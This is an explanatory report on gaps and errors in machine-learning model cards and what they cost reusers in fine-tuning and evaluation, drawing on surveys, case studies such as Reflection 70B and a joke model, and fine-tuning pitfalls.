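These low percentages don't contradict the interviews. Jiang and colleagues recorded whether an engineer had ever had a documentation problem, while the other researchers classified each question by topic. An engineer who has tried 50 models and found three bad cards would mention them in an interview, but might never have posted about any of them.

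The percentages don't show how often reuse goes wrong, because people mostly write to a forum when they are stuck. The counts are more useful for comparing kinds of problems, though a missing instruction can be counted under "deployment" or "memory" because that's where the user noticed the failure.

### Do authors and reusers want the same information?

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. Both groups answered the same 16 questions about how they find, document and trace models, plus a few specific to their role. A survey can reach people who never post about their problems online.

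The researchers identified model authors from 505,277 language models and reusers from 169,314 applications whose code loads a Hugging Face model. They could contact only people with public email addresses. In April and May 2026, they invited a random sample from each group, then a second round of people who had been active in the previous six months. About 7% of the authors and 5% of the reusers replied. Most of the reusers who replied came from the second round, so the results represent people currently working with models better than everyone who has ever tried one.

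Each person picked the three risks of reuse that worried them most.

| Risk | Authors | Reusers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance doesn't match claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Results can't be reproduced | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Licence violations | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Hidden bias in outputs | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Problems with training data | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Reliance on unmaintained models | 22.0% | 9.5% |

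The reusers' two main worries match the two complaints that dominated the interviews three years earlier. One reuser wrote that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". The researchers recruited the two groups quite differently, so the agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone, although both groups consist of the few people who chose to reply.

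The evidence that authors and reusers differ is weaker. Thirty of the 95 reusers and 9 of the 50 authors were worried about documentation. If the groups didn't differ, chance would still produce a gap this large in about 8% of such surveys. For unmet performance claims, the figure is over 20%.

Ajibode and colleagues also describe documentation as a special priority for reusers when they choose a model, because it came second on their list, after model size. For authors, knowing the base model came second. But a larger share of authors (47.5%) than reusers (37.5%) called documentation critical, because authors rated more things as critical. When the researchers took the full range of ratings into account, documentation had almost the same weight in both groups. Authors thus seem to value documentation when they are choosing a model themselves.

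Model authors and reusers disagreed most clearly about where information belongs. The survey asked authors where they put 20 types of information and reusers where they expect to find them, and the answers differed significantly for 16 types. For training settings, 67.5% of authors use the README, while 42.0% of reusers look for a separate configuration file. When the settings are in README text, reusers have to copy them by hand instead of having a program load them from a file.

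Some of the disagreement may come from using different names for the same document, however. For evaluation results, 65.0% of authors named the README and 37.7% of reusers named the model card. On Hugging Face, the README and the model card are the same file. Reusers might also have thought of the README in a model's GitHub code repository, which is a different document.

"When Model Release Meets Model Reuse" has as one of its main conclusions that information is often misplaced rather than missing, but its method weakens this conclusion. Ajibode and colleagues asked people about their habits and did not check what their repositories contained. Model authors' own answers suggest that a lot is missing as well. Only 22.0% said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models, and model authors most often blamed a lack of time.

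The answers about lineage are better evidence that information is both scattered and missing. When asked what makes a model's origins hard to trace, 54.0% of authors and 42.1% of reusers named information spread across GitHub, Hugging Face and papers. 40.0% of authors and 45.3% of reusers said that the base model's creators hadn't documented it.

The two groups also favoured different remedies. Authors preferred standard names and version numbers, which would help them track their own releases. Reusers preferred a compulsory card template and a rule requiring authors to declare which models and data they built on. Both requirements would mean more work for authors at release and less for everyone who downloads the model afterwards.

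### What do reusers do when the card fails them?

Reusers in the survey said they generally search the model's GitHub repository, its paper and community discussions for missing details. If that isn't enough, they run small experiments. One person measures memory use and speed directly because the documentation leaves them out. Another uses poorly documented models only as experimental baselines and said, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse".

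These checks take time, but none of these researchers measured how much. In the survey, only 8.6% of the reusers who answered said that choosing a model was hard, 40% found it easy, and the rest were neutral. Ajibode and colleagues argue that those who found it easy have learned good workarounds and don't find the documentation adequate. But they report no result that links finding the choice easy with using workarounds, and some of these people may just stick to well-known models with decent cards.

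Many reusers eventually give up and switch to another model, which is easy on a site with two million of them. They have little reason to post a question first, so counts of forum threads and GitHub issues probably miss many cases where a card failed completely. The model's author also receives no complaint that might prompt a correction.

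## How do model cards contradict the models they describe?

Wrong statements in model cards are harder to notice than gaps. Some are mistakes the author made when writing the card. Others were correct until someone replaced the weights or changed the software that runs the model. A few authors publish claims they know to be false. Any of these can leave a reuser with a model that doesn't behave as its card describes, but a check that catches one kind can easily miss the others.

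### A model under the wrong name

Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers from four collections: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision and Keras Applications. They chose 36 network designs that at least two collections offered, so an engineer might expect the copies to be interchangeable. They inspected the networks' structure and counted the floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) each needs to process an image. For accuracy, they compared the figures the collections published and did not run their own measurements, so their results show that the claims differ but not that any of them is false.

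The clearest error involved SqueezeNet, a small network suited to devices with little computing power. Torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 819.08 million operations per image, 2.31 times as many as ONNX's model of the same name. ONNX also offered SqueezeNet 1.1, which it advertised as needing 2.4 times less computation than version 1.0, but its two versions needed the same number of operations. Montes and colleagues concluded that ONNX had been offering version 1.1 under both names.

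Suppose an engineer has ONNX's "1.0" running in a phone app at 40 milliseconds per picture and needs to get below 20. If running time falls in proportion to computation, version 1.1 should take about 17 milliseconds. The engineer swaps the files, tests again and still gets 40. The new model runs without crashing and labels pictures correctly. The engineer will probably suspect the phone's memory, the code that loads the pictures or a mistake in the swap, and could spend days on each. Few people would think to check whether the old model was already version 1.1, which they could do by counting the operations in both files.

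The wrong label can also distort comparisons. A researcher who tests a new network against ONNX's "1.0" is actually using the faster version as the baseline, and will understate how much the new network improves on the real 1.0.

The accuracy gaps are harder to interpret. Keras reported 76.6% for ResNet V1 152 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, while Torchvision reported 78.31% for a model of the same name, a difference of about 855 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Torchvision's ResNet V1 101, a smaller network, reached 77.37%, so an engineer who chose the larger one from Keras would run more layers and apparently get worse results. Both collections' figures may be correct for their own weights, since two teams can train the same design and end up with different models. Differences in how they ran the tests could also account for part of the gap. It would therefore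 be a mistake to take the accuracy from one collection and the weights from the other.

The highest and lowest claims differed by more than 0.96 percentage points for 12 of the 35 designs with comparable figures.

Some of the networks also differed from the papers that introduced them. Torchvision's AlexNet had 64 filters in its first layer, not the 96 specified in the paper Montes and colleagues used for comparison, and it lacked that paper's normalization layers. This is a weaker example than SqueezeNet because Torchvision cited a different paper by the same first author. Keras's ResNet V2 50 contained connections that the original design doesn't have, but it needed fewer operations than ONNX's version (3.49 billion against 4.12 billion) and reported slightly higher accuracy (76% against 75.81%). Most engineers would be happy with those differences, but they would be a problem for someone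 trying to reproduce the original paper.

In another case the documentation was correct but easy to misread. TensorFlow's ResNet V2 models needed over 85% more operations than the most efficient versions elsewhere, largely because they took images 299 pixels square instead of 224. The larger image has about 78% more pixels. TensorFlow's documentation stated the image size but not the extra computation it required.

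Montes and colleagues suggest that a name such as "ResNet" in these collections means only "based on ResNet". That seems right, and it makes the name a poor substitute for a description of the network.

### What a version number means on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, authors name their own models, whereas the maintainers of Keras or Torchvision choose the names for every model in the collection. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face and found 148 naming practices (*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, 2024).

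Ordinary software often uses semantic versioning. In a version number such as 2.4.1, developers raise the first part when a change may break programs that rely on the software, the second when they add features, and the third when they fix bugs. Hugging Face has no official equivalent for models, so authors put version information in the repository's name, if they record it at all. These numbers can be ambiguous. The "1.1" in eachadea/ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1 presumably refers to the version of Vicuna, the model someone converted, not the version of the converted file.

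Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Not all of these changes would matter to people who reuse the model, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the file. But when the weights themselves change, the card describes a model that the repository no longer supplies by default.

Suppose an author publishes a summarising model in March with a score of 71% in its card, then uploads retrained weights to the same repository in June without updating the card. Software that loads the model by name will fetch the June weights the next time it downloads the model. A company that tested the model in April may be running weights it has never tested, and any servers that kept the March weights may give different answers from the rest. The company's engineers can prevent this by setting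 the software to load one fixed revision, but they still need to know whether the 71% score belongs to that revision.

Comparing version numbers doesn't help much either. Ajibode and colleagues found an average of 31 changes in major versions and 10 in minor ones, but no significant difference between the two across nine categories of change. They take this as a sign that authors often choose the numbers arbitrarily. The threefold difference in the averages suggests that the numbers partly reflect how much has changed. But someone deciding whether to upgrade needs to know whether an update affects the training data, the configuration or the model's performance, and can't learn that from the version number.

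Names also often omit how a model was modified. Only 17% of the modified models used a keyword that identified the type of modification, such as fine-tuning or quantization. In a preliminary look at 50 random repositories, the researchers found two models by the same author, test_classifier and emotion_text_classifier, with the same base model and nearly identical configurations. Neither page listed the dataset, so a reader can't tell whether the models are different or copies of each other.

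### When the software changes and the model doesn't

A card can go out of date even if nobody touches the repository. UMT5, a family of multilingual text models, joined the Transformers library in July 2023, according to Hugging Face's *UMT5* documentation. In September 2025, the file list for Hugging Face's *umt5-small* showed that the README, configuration file and weights had not changed for about two years. The following summer, a fault in Transformers itself affected UMT5.

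*Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) explains that on 30 July 2026 Hugging Face switched the related T5 models to a PyTorch routine for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different parts of a text. As a side effect, UMT5's decoder, the half of the model that writes the output, could now use tokens that came after the one it was predicting.

This matters most in training. To save time, the software gives the decoder the whole correct output at once and uses a mask to hide the words it hasn't reached yet. If the correct output is "The cat sleeps", the decoder should predict "cat" from only "The" and the input text. Without a working mask, the decoder also has access to "cat", and training rewards it for copying the word, which it can't do in real use because there is no finished sentence to copy from.

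Someone who fine-tuned UMT5 with the faulty code would therefore probably have seen the training error fall unusually fast, then ended up with a model that wrote badly. They might have blamed their data or their settings. UMT5's card would not have helped, because its description of the model was as accurate as before.

The fault produced no error message and stayed in the main branch, the shared development copy of the code, until 28 September. People who install numbered releases would have encountered it only if Hugging Face made a release from that branch during those two months. According to a session description from PyTorch Conference EU (2026), other projects, including the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, treat Transformers' model definitions as the reference versions. A mistake in those definitions can therefore spread to software whose users have never installed Transformers.

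Hugging Face tests its Transformers library extensively. The *Transformers documentation* lists faithfulness to official results as a core principle. The library supports more than 750 types of model, and Ziadé reports a suite of over 88,000 tests on CPUs plus a daily run of over 200,000 on GPUs. The tests most likely to reveal a fault like this one load real models on real hardware, and running them all on every proposed change would keep many GPUs busy all day. Hugging Face runs only some of them on each change and leaves the rest to scheduled runs, so a fault can enter the main branch before it is found.

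### Model integration contracts

Ziadé's proposed remedy is the model integration contract, a set of checks on whether a particular kind of model still works in a particular framework. Park (2026), in *특정 프레임워크에서 모델이 버그없이 동작하는지를 확인하기 위한 Transformers 모델 통합 계약(MIC) 제안*, a detailed account on the Korean PyTorch forum, describes its three parts:

- The fixture is a shrunken model. Developers start from a real model's configuration and reduce the number and width of the layers, but they keep every type of layer and leave the tokenizer files alone. The UMT5 fixture has 66 MB of weights, compared with 1,227 MB for the original, so it runs without a GPU.
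- The usage path is a document with working code for something people do with the model, such as generating text or taking one training step.
- The baselines are the outputs that the code produced earlier, which a person has reviewed.

The framework's developers then rerun the usage path after each code change. If the outputs still match the baselines, the contract holds. The contract for SmolLM, a small language model, gives the model prompts such as "The capital of France is" and compares the tokens it generates with a recorded answer. It also compares the training loss and checks that a training step changes the weights.

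These comparisons are the important part. Transformers already had tiny test models, but their simplified settings leave out features of the real ones. In experiments that Park reports, the developers planted 126 faults and tried a check that only established whether a model ran. The check caught none of them, and it would also have passed the faulty UMT5, which ran without an error.

When the developers replayed the project's history, the small UMT5 model flagged one fault in all 597 versions of the code that contained it. This was the only one of five real faults that the contracts caught over the full five months of the replay. They missed the other four because no usage path called the part of the library that had broken. Adding more usage paths should help, although someone has to anticipate what people will do with each model.

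The system is also very new. Hugging Face had published 223 contract repositories by 4 November 2026. A failed contract currently produces a report but doesn't stop a developer from merging the change.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had asked for something similar in August 2025. He complained that open-weight models tend to come with "loose instructions for running them on a single platform", and that other people's conversions and hosting services then introduce differences that are hard to diagnose. A shared set of tests would let each converter and hosting service check its own version. The contracts could be a template for those tests, but so far they mainly protect one library from its own changes.

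Contracts also do little to correct a card. A contract compares the current software's output with an earlier output, so it can't detect a statement that was wrong from the start. A shrunken model also can't confirm a benchmark score. The tested example code is in the contract's repository, so the example in the original model's README can still break.

### The joke model

In July 2026 a Hugging Face user published a language model that responded to questions with the statement that Egypt had beaten Australia in the World Cup. The card for AliesTaha, in *fable-traces*, describes it as "a compact instruction-tuned language model" for short conversational replies, but a disclaimer at the very bottom reads "This is a joke. This is not an actual model." The card also lists the base model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507), parameter count, numerical precision, prompt format and Apache 2.0 licence, and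 includes code for running the model.

The disclaimer apparently came late. On AliesTaha's discussion board, a user who wanted the model removed wrote that "it was added later" and told others to check the commit history. Another user accepted this but replied that the author had at least added it, and that the joke was clear from the original post on X. People who found the model on Hugging Face may not have read that post. The first thread on the board is titled "Is it legit?", and in the second a user asks whether the author will release the dataset.

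The name made the model easy to mistake for a serious one. Developers train small models on "traces", or recorded outputs from a stronger model. Parable, a coding model made from the closely related Qwen3-4B, lists a dataset called Fable-5-traces in its card. One person complained on AliesTaha's board that beginners who searched for "fable" in Unsloth Studio, a program for running models at home, would find the joke model and download it. By 28 July the site showed 5,345 downloads in the past month. Many of those people may have known it was a joke, so the figure doesn't measure how many it fooled.

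Most of the technical details in the card appear to have been accurate. Only the description of the model's purpose was false, so software that checks for missing fields would have found little wrong with the card. Running the card's own example would probably have exposed the joke, because the prompt is a request for something interesting.

Other users then made copies. gopi87's *fable-traces-Q8_0-GGUF* is a version in a format for home computers, made by an automatic conversion tool. Its card has no warning of its own, only a link to the original card for more details, and the site showed 151 downloads in a month. sakamakismile documented *fable-traces-NVFP4* much better, opening the card with a warning that this is a quantized joke model, reporting that quick reasoning tests "failed badly", and telling readers to treat the benchmark figures as measures of speed only. Such warnings matter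 because a correction to the original card doesn't reach the copies, and someone who finds gopi87's copy through a search has to follow the link to learn that it's a joke model.

### Reflection 70B

A much more serious dispute arose in September 2024 over Reflection 70B, a language model from the New York startup HyperWrite. HyperWrite's chief executive, Matt Shumer, announced it on 6 September as "the world's top open-source model", with leading benchmark scores. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reported that outside testers could not reproduce some of those scores. There was also doubt about whether the base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 or the older Llama 3.

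The testing company Artificial Analysis published its own results a day after the announcement. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Reflection 70B scored below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it had supposedly improved on. Shumer blamed a problem with uploading the weights to Hugging Face.

That explanation was plausible, and outsiders could test it, since the correct files should do better than faulty ones. Shumer first gave a few people access to a private version running on a server. Artificial Analysis got better results from it but couldn't confirm which model it was testing. The Decoder reported that HyperWrite's newly uploaded weights then did significantly worse than the private version. Users also found evidence that the Reflection service was sometimes passing questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival model from Anthropic.

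Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, 2024). The founder of Glaive, the startup that supplied the training data, released a post-mortem almost a month after the launch, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*.

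The failed re-upload counts against the original explanation, but it doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive, since a small team can lose track of which files produced which scores. The reason made little practical difference to people who had downloaded the model, because their weights were worse than the announcement promised. Only a test of the downloadable files could show what reusers were getting, because whoever ran the server for the private version could choose which model answered.

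### Matching the check to the fault

Each of these faults would have survived at least one sensible-looking check.

| Case | Cause | A check that could reveal it | A check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 offered as 1.0 | Error | Counting the network's operations | Classifying a few sample images |
| New weights under an old name | Staleness | Comparing the current revision with the one tested | Rereading the card |
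| UMT5's decoder | Staleness | Repeating a recorded training step after a software update | Looking for changes in the model's files |
| fable-traces | Joke | Asking the model a question | Scoring the card for completeness |
| Reflection 70B | Disputed | Independent tests of the downloaded weights | Testing the developer's private service |

The cause of a contradiction also affects what a reuser should do next. If the author made a mistake, they can correct it once someone points it out, and the rest of the card may be sound. If the card is out of date, going back to the earlier weights or software will often restore the behaviour it describes. If the author was deceptive, everything else they wrote is in doubt, including the base model and the licence, and reusers would have to check those details against sources the author doesn't control.

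## What does poor documentation cost when fine-tuning a model?

A gap in a model card can make fine-tuning more expensive, because the reuser may discover it only after paying for a training run. Little is lost if the job crashes in its first minute, but a job that runs for a day and produces a slightly worse model wastes a day of computing, plus the time it takes someone to notice.

### Picking the version to start from

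Developers often publish a language model in two versions. They train one only to continue text, and often put "Base" in its name. The other is instruction-tuned, meaning they trained it further to answer requests. Either can be the base model for fine-tuning, so "plain version" is a clearer name for the first.

Liu and colleagues report that one Hugging Face user wanted to train Llama 3.1 on Korean, which the instruction-tuned version didn't support, and asked whether to start from the base version instead. The two versions need different handling. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that training instruction-tuned models on sentences without any chat format "strongly degraded" their ability to follow instructions. The researchers then formatted each sentence as a user message. Treating a base model as a chat model can also cause problems. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*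 (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning program, notes that some base models, including Qwen's, come with a chat template. Finding a template in the repository therefore doesn't show whether a model has been trained for conversation, and the program will apply the template either way.

Even a correct "base model" label doesn't tell users how the model will respond to a question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models on 500 maths questions. Without any prompt template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base mostly continued the text, as a base model should.

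### One question in two chat formats

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but they expect different chat formats. Suppose a training example has the question "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the reply "The sun." Going by the formats in Hugging Face's documentation, the two models need these sequences:

| Position | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
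| 1 | Start-of-text token | Marker for the user |
| 2 | Marker that opens an instruction | The question |
| 3 | The question | End-of-sequence token |
| 4 | Marker that closes an instruction | Marker for the assistant |
| 5 | "The sun." | "The sun." |
| 6 | End-of-sequence token | End-of-sequence token |

Training adjusts the weights to make each correct token more likely, given the ones before it. Many people count only the reply towards the training error. If each word is one token, Zephyr learns four things from this reply:

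1. After the assistant marker, write "The".
2. After "The", write "sun".
3. After "sun", write a full stop.
4. After the full stop, write the end-of-sequence token.

Suppose Zephyr's card doesn't give the prompt format, and the reuser copies Mistral's from a tutorial. The model is then first trained to write "The" after the marker that closes an instruction in Mistral's format. The training program accepts the examples because any text is valid training data. The training error probably falls as usual, since the markers are identical in every example and easy to learn.

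When someone uses the fine-tuned model, chat software normally reads the template stored with the tokenizer. That template is still in Zephyr's format, so the software inserts Zephyr's assistant marker. The fine-tuning taught the model to reply after Mistral's marker instead, so the new skill may show only weakly or not at all. If the reuser also tests with Mistral's format, the model will seem fine, and the next person to download it will have the problem.

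Raschka's guide for people who train language models, *why prompt templates matter*, lists typical symptoms of a prompt template mismatch. The model may repeat the user's words, write both sides of the conversation or print role markers in its replies. It can still answer simple requests correctly, so a quick trial may not reveal the problem.

Storing the template with the tokenizer has reduced the confusion but not removed it. One user in the Hugging Face threads struggled to fine-tune Llama 3.1 because online tutorials formatted the data in different ways. Knowing an older model from the same family isn't enough either. In the example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, an empty pair of markers for the model's reasoning follows the familiar marker for the assistant's reply.

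A template also doesn't fully determine which tokens the model should learn from. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that its training software deletes the reasoning from all but the last reply and trains only on that reply. Training on every reply would teach the model to answer most questions without reasoning first.

### Can more training repair a mismatch?

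Fine-tuning can make up for a poorly matched prompt template, but the result depends on the training questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 33.1% on five maths tests with no template and 7.9% with one designed for DeepSeek's R1 models. After training on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% with or without the template.

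Training therefore seemed to add about 32 points with the mismatched template but only about 7 without one. Most of the larger gain came from recovering performance that the mismatch had taken away. The mismatch also made the choice of training questions matter more. With the R1 template, narrow question sets led to a lower final score, so a reuser may need to collect more varied data as well as pay for more training.

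*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that changing the template can be useful. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths problems, testing it with a different template cut the success rate of harmful requests from 22.75% to 4.50%, and the model stayed about as helpful. But they had to fit their templates to the message format of OpenAI's interface, so they probably changed the wording around each question and not the underlying control tokens. The result supports changing the prompt deliberately and testing the effect, but it offers little reassurance to someone who doesn't know which format the model expects.

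### Models that don't learn to stop

If the training data lacks the end-of-sequence token, the model learns to write "The sun." but not to stop there. The software running the model keeps generating tokens until the model produces an end token or the output reaches a length limit. The model may add sentences nobody asked for, or write another user question and answer that too.

The end-of-sequence token can be in the training data and still have no effect. Training programs usually process several examples together and fill out the shorter ones with a padding token, which they ignore when calculating the error. Some models have no padding token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) had to define one for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-sequence token for padding too. The program then also ignores the real end of each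 reply, so the model isn't trained to stop.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that summarisation models often failed to stop generating text when they were trained with the end-of-sequence token also used for padding. With a separate padding token, the final model always learned to end its summaries. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has included a similar warning. A line in the model card naming a suitable padding token would prevent this problem.

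Qwen2.5-1.5B has a related fault. Its chat template ends each message with a token that the training program treats as the end of the sequence only if explicitly set to do so. Without this setting, the model's replies may not end properly.

Special tokens can also appear twice. Many templates insert the start-of-text token, and the tokenizer may then add another. The duplicate can make the model perform worse, although the text looks almost the same on screen.

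A missing template is easier to deal with than a wrong one. In 2023, Hugging Face's software fell back on a default template for the model's general type, and users got no warning if it was wrong. According to a forum answer, *SFT Trainer and chat templates*, formatting a conversation without a template now fails. The failure is annoying, but the user then knows to look for the right format.

### Images, training settings and memory

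Many models that read images put image tokens in the same sequence as the text, so truncating a long example can remove some of the image tokens and cause an error. Scaling the pixels incorrectly is more dangerous because the input still has the right shape and training continues without an error.

One user fine-tuned Florence-2, a small vision model, on a Chinese dataset. The model learned to write captions in Chinese, but the user reported that the captions had zero accuracy. The cause may have been the training method rather than poor documentation, since the user trained only the language part of the model and kept the image-reading part fixed. Still, a tested fine-tuning recipe in the model card would have given the user something to compare with.

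Training settings are only useful if the reader knows which training method they were for. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 0.0001 for adapters, which is higher than is typical for full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. If a card lists a rate of 0.00002 without saying it was for full fine-tuning, someone training an adapter may copy it, see slow progress and poor results, and conclude that the data was bad.

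Earlier training data affects how much fine-tuning can achieve. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Llama-3.2-3B's maths only slightly, but worked much better after they had trained the model further on mathematical text. A reuser who doesn't know what data a model was trained on can't easily predict which result to expect. Even these researchers had to guess why Qwen2.5-Math did so well without a template, and suspected that its developers had trained it on questions and answers joined together as plain text.

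Memory needs are easier to work out, but a figure for running a model can mislead someone who wants to train it. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision and 28 GB at 32-bit precision. Full fine-tuning at 32-bit precision with the common Adam method needs about 112 GB, not counting the memory for the training examples. Hugging Face's training program loads models at 32-bit precision by default, while its general library now uses the precision set in the model's configuration file. A model that loads easily on a 24 GB graphics card can therefore fail as soon as training begins.

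### Which faults stop the job?

| What is missing or wrong | Usual result | Does an error appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The model doesn't load | Often |
| No chat template | The program can't format the conversations | Yes, in current software |
| Wrong chat template | Weaker or odd replies | No |
| End-of-sequence or padding token | Replies run on | No |
| Image preparation | A crash, or poor answers | Sometimes |
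| Learning rate | A poor result | Rarely |
| Memory needs | The GPU runs out of memory | Yes |
| Required library version | A crash, a stall or strange output | Often |

Failure reports from GitHub broadly fit this pattern. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. Faults in the tokenizer or text processing caused wrong output in 41 cases and crashes in only 10. Of these 51 faults, 37 involved special tokens. Incorrect settings caused 63 cases of wrong output and 72 crashes. These counts include failures when running models as well as when training them, and the tokenizer faults were software bugs, so the counts show what effects such errors can have, but not how often a model card caused them.

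### How often does fine-tuning go wrong?

Of the 705 failures, 150 occurred during fine-tuning. Most were crashes, and the most common causes were mistakes in the user's own settings or code. Yu and colleagues attributed 50 failures to incorrect fine-tuning settings, typically those for dividing the work among several GPUs. Only 16 reports in the whole collection described odd behaviour during training, such as a model that failed to improve.

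That small number probably understates how common silent faults are, because people may never notice that their model is a little worse than it could have been. Some training faults will also surface later, when someone else runs the model, and look like a problem with running it.

A silent fault can stall training as well as lower the model's quality. One Llama 3 training job stayed at 0% for more than five hours without an error message. Yu and colleagues traced the problem to an outdated version of the Transformers library. If the documentation had listed a minimum version, a user who read it could have avoided most of the delay.

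Documentation isn't one of the study's main categories of cause. The researchers also excluded general questions about usage, so someone who asked before starting which template to use wouldn't be in the data. We can't tell from the study how many of the 50 incorrect settings came from missing instructions and how many from instructions the user ignored.

In about a fifth of the 49 Hugging Face threads on fine-tuning, users asked for help with the process itself. There were also 13 threads about LoRA, a popular adapter method, 7 about training data and 4 about training settings. Questions about fine-tuning were more common for small models, making up 25.0% of the topic labels for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) but 4.0% for Gemma 3 (27 billion). Liu and colleagues attribute this to small models being cheaper to train. If so, many of the people asking can't afford many failed runs.

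### What might three missing settings cost?

Suppose a model card leaves out the chat format, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and someone reusing the model can think of three plausible values for each. Trying every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs, when one might have been enough with a complete card.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs. Repeating a job of that size 27 times (the matching number is a coincidence) would take the same machine 729 hours, or about a month.

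Hardly anyone would try every combination. Someone reusing the model can often find the chat format by printing one formatted example, which leaves nine combinations of the other two settings. Even with all three unknown, changing one setting at a time would take seven runs, one for the first attempt and two for the alternatives to each setting. This can miss a good combination, but people often accept that risk.

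Stopping weak runs early saves more time. If the reuser gives all 27 combinations a tenth of the full training time and finishes only the best three, the total equals 5.4 full runs, or about six days on that machine. Trials on a smaller model or a sample of the data can take even less time. Raschka also recommends checking the special tokens and generating a few replies before starting a long run, which should catch a wrong end token in minutes. These savings aren't certain, because a setting that looks best early may not be best at the end.

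The comparison with a single run also overstates how much a good model card would save. The original author's learning rate suited the original data, and a careful reuser with different data would probably try a few values anyway. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the engineer's time and assumes that the reuser knows something is missing. Someone who trains once with the wrong format does no extra runs but publishes a worse model.

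No one has measured the hours, computing time or accuracy that people lose to poor documentation. Yu and colleagues counted failures, and the Hugging Face research counted discussions. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with a mismatched template, but they chose the mismatch on purpose. To better estimate the losses, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same model and task, remove the training details from one group's card, and record how long each group takes and how well its model works.

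## What does poor documentation cost when evaluating a model?

People who reuse models look at the test scores in model cards to decide which models are worth trying, but the same weights can score very differently on the same test. Two of the 12 engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed had sometimes been unable to reproduce an author's claimed results after following the author's steps with the same model and data, and even the same hardware configuration.

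*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap came from the evaluation harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. A rival model with a score of 55 would look better or worse than LLaMA depending on which LLaMA score its author quoted.

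### What does a score need to come with?

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs at least eight pieces of information.

| Setting | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Authors can replace the weights under the same name, and the serving software can also change the output |
| Benchmark version | Makers revise tests, and some scores cover only part of one |
| Prompt | The wording may or may not tell the model how to present its answer |
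| Chat template | Chat models expect particular markers around each message |
| Examples shown | A model that sees 25 solved examples has an easier task than one that sees none |
| Sampling settings | Temperature controls how random the answers are, and a low token limit can cut them off |
| Tools | A model may have a calculator, a web browser or a whole agent program around it |
| Scoring code | Programs differ in how they find the answer in a reply and in what they count |

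A benchmark's name often leaves out one of these settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the full test. The effect of tools is hard to predict even for closely related models. On one agent test in Batzner and colleagues' data, switching from one agent program to another substantially raised one Claude Opus version's accuracy and lowered another's.

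Scoring code can change a result even when the model's output stays the same. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. The software adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text (L), divides it by the number of units in the text (N), and calculates exp(L/N). Some programs count tokens as the units and others count words. Batzner and colleagues give both figures for two models on the same text:

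| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

L is the same in both columns, which differ only in the unit counted. Llama-2's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. The figures imply that Llama-2's tokenizer splits this text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's into about 1.05, so Llama-2's error is averaged over more tokens.

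People often use perplexity to check whether quantization has damaged a model. If the card for Llama-2 gave a perplexity of 5.47 without saying whether that was per token or per word, someone who measured 8.79 per word after quantizing the model would think they had damaged it, even though the quantized copy might be as good as the original.

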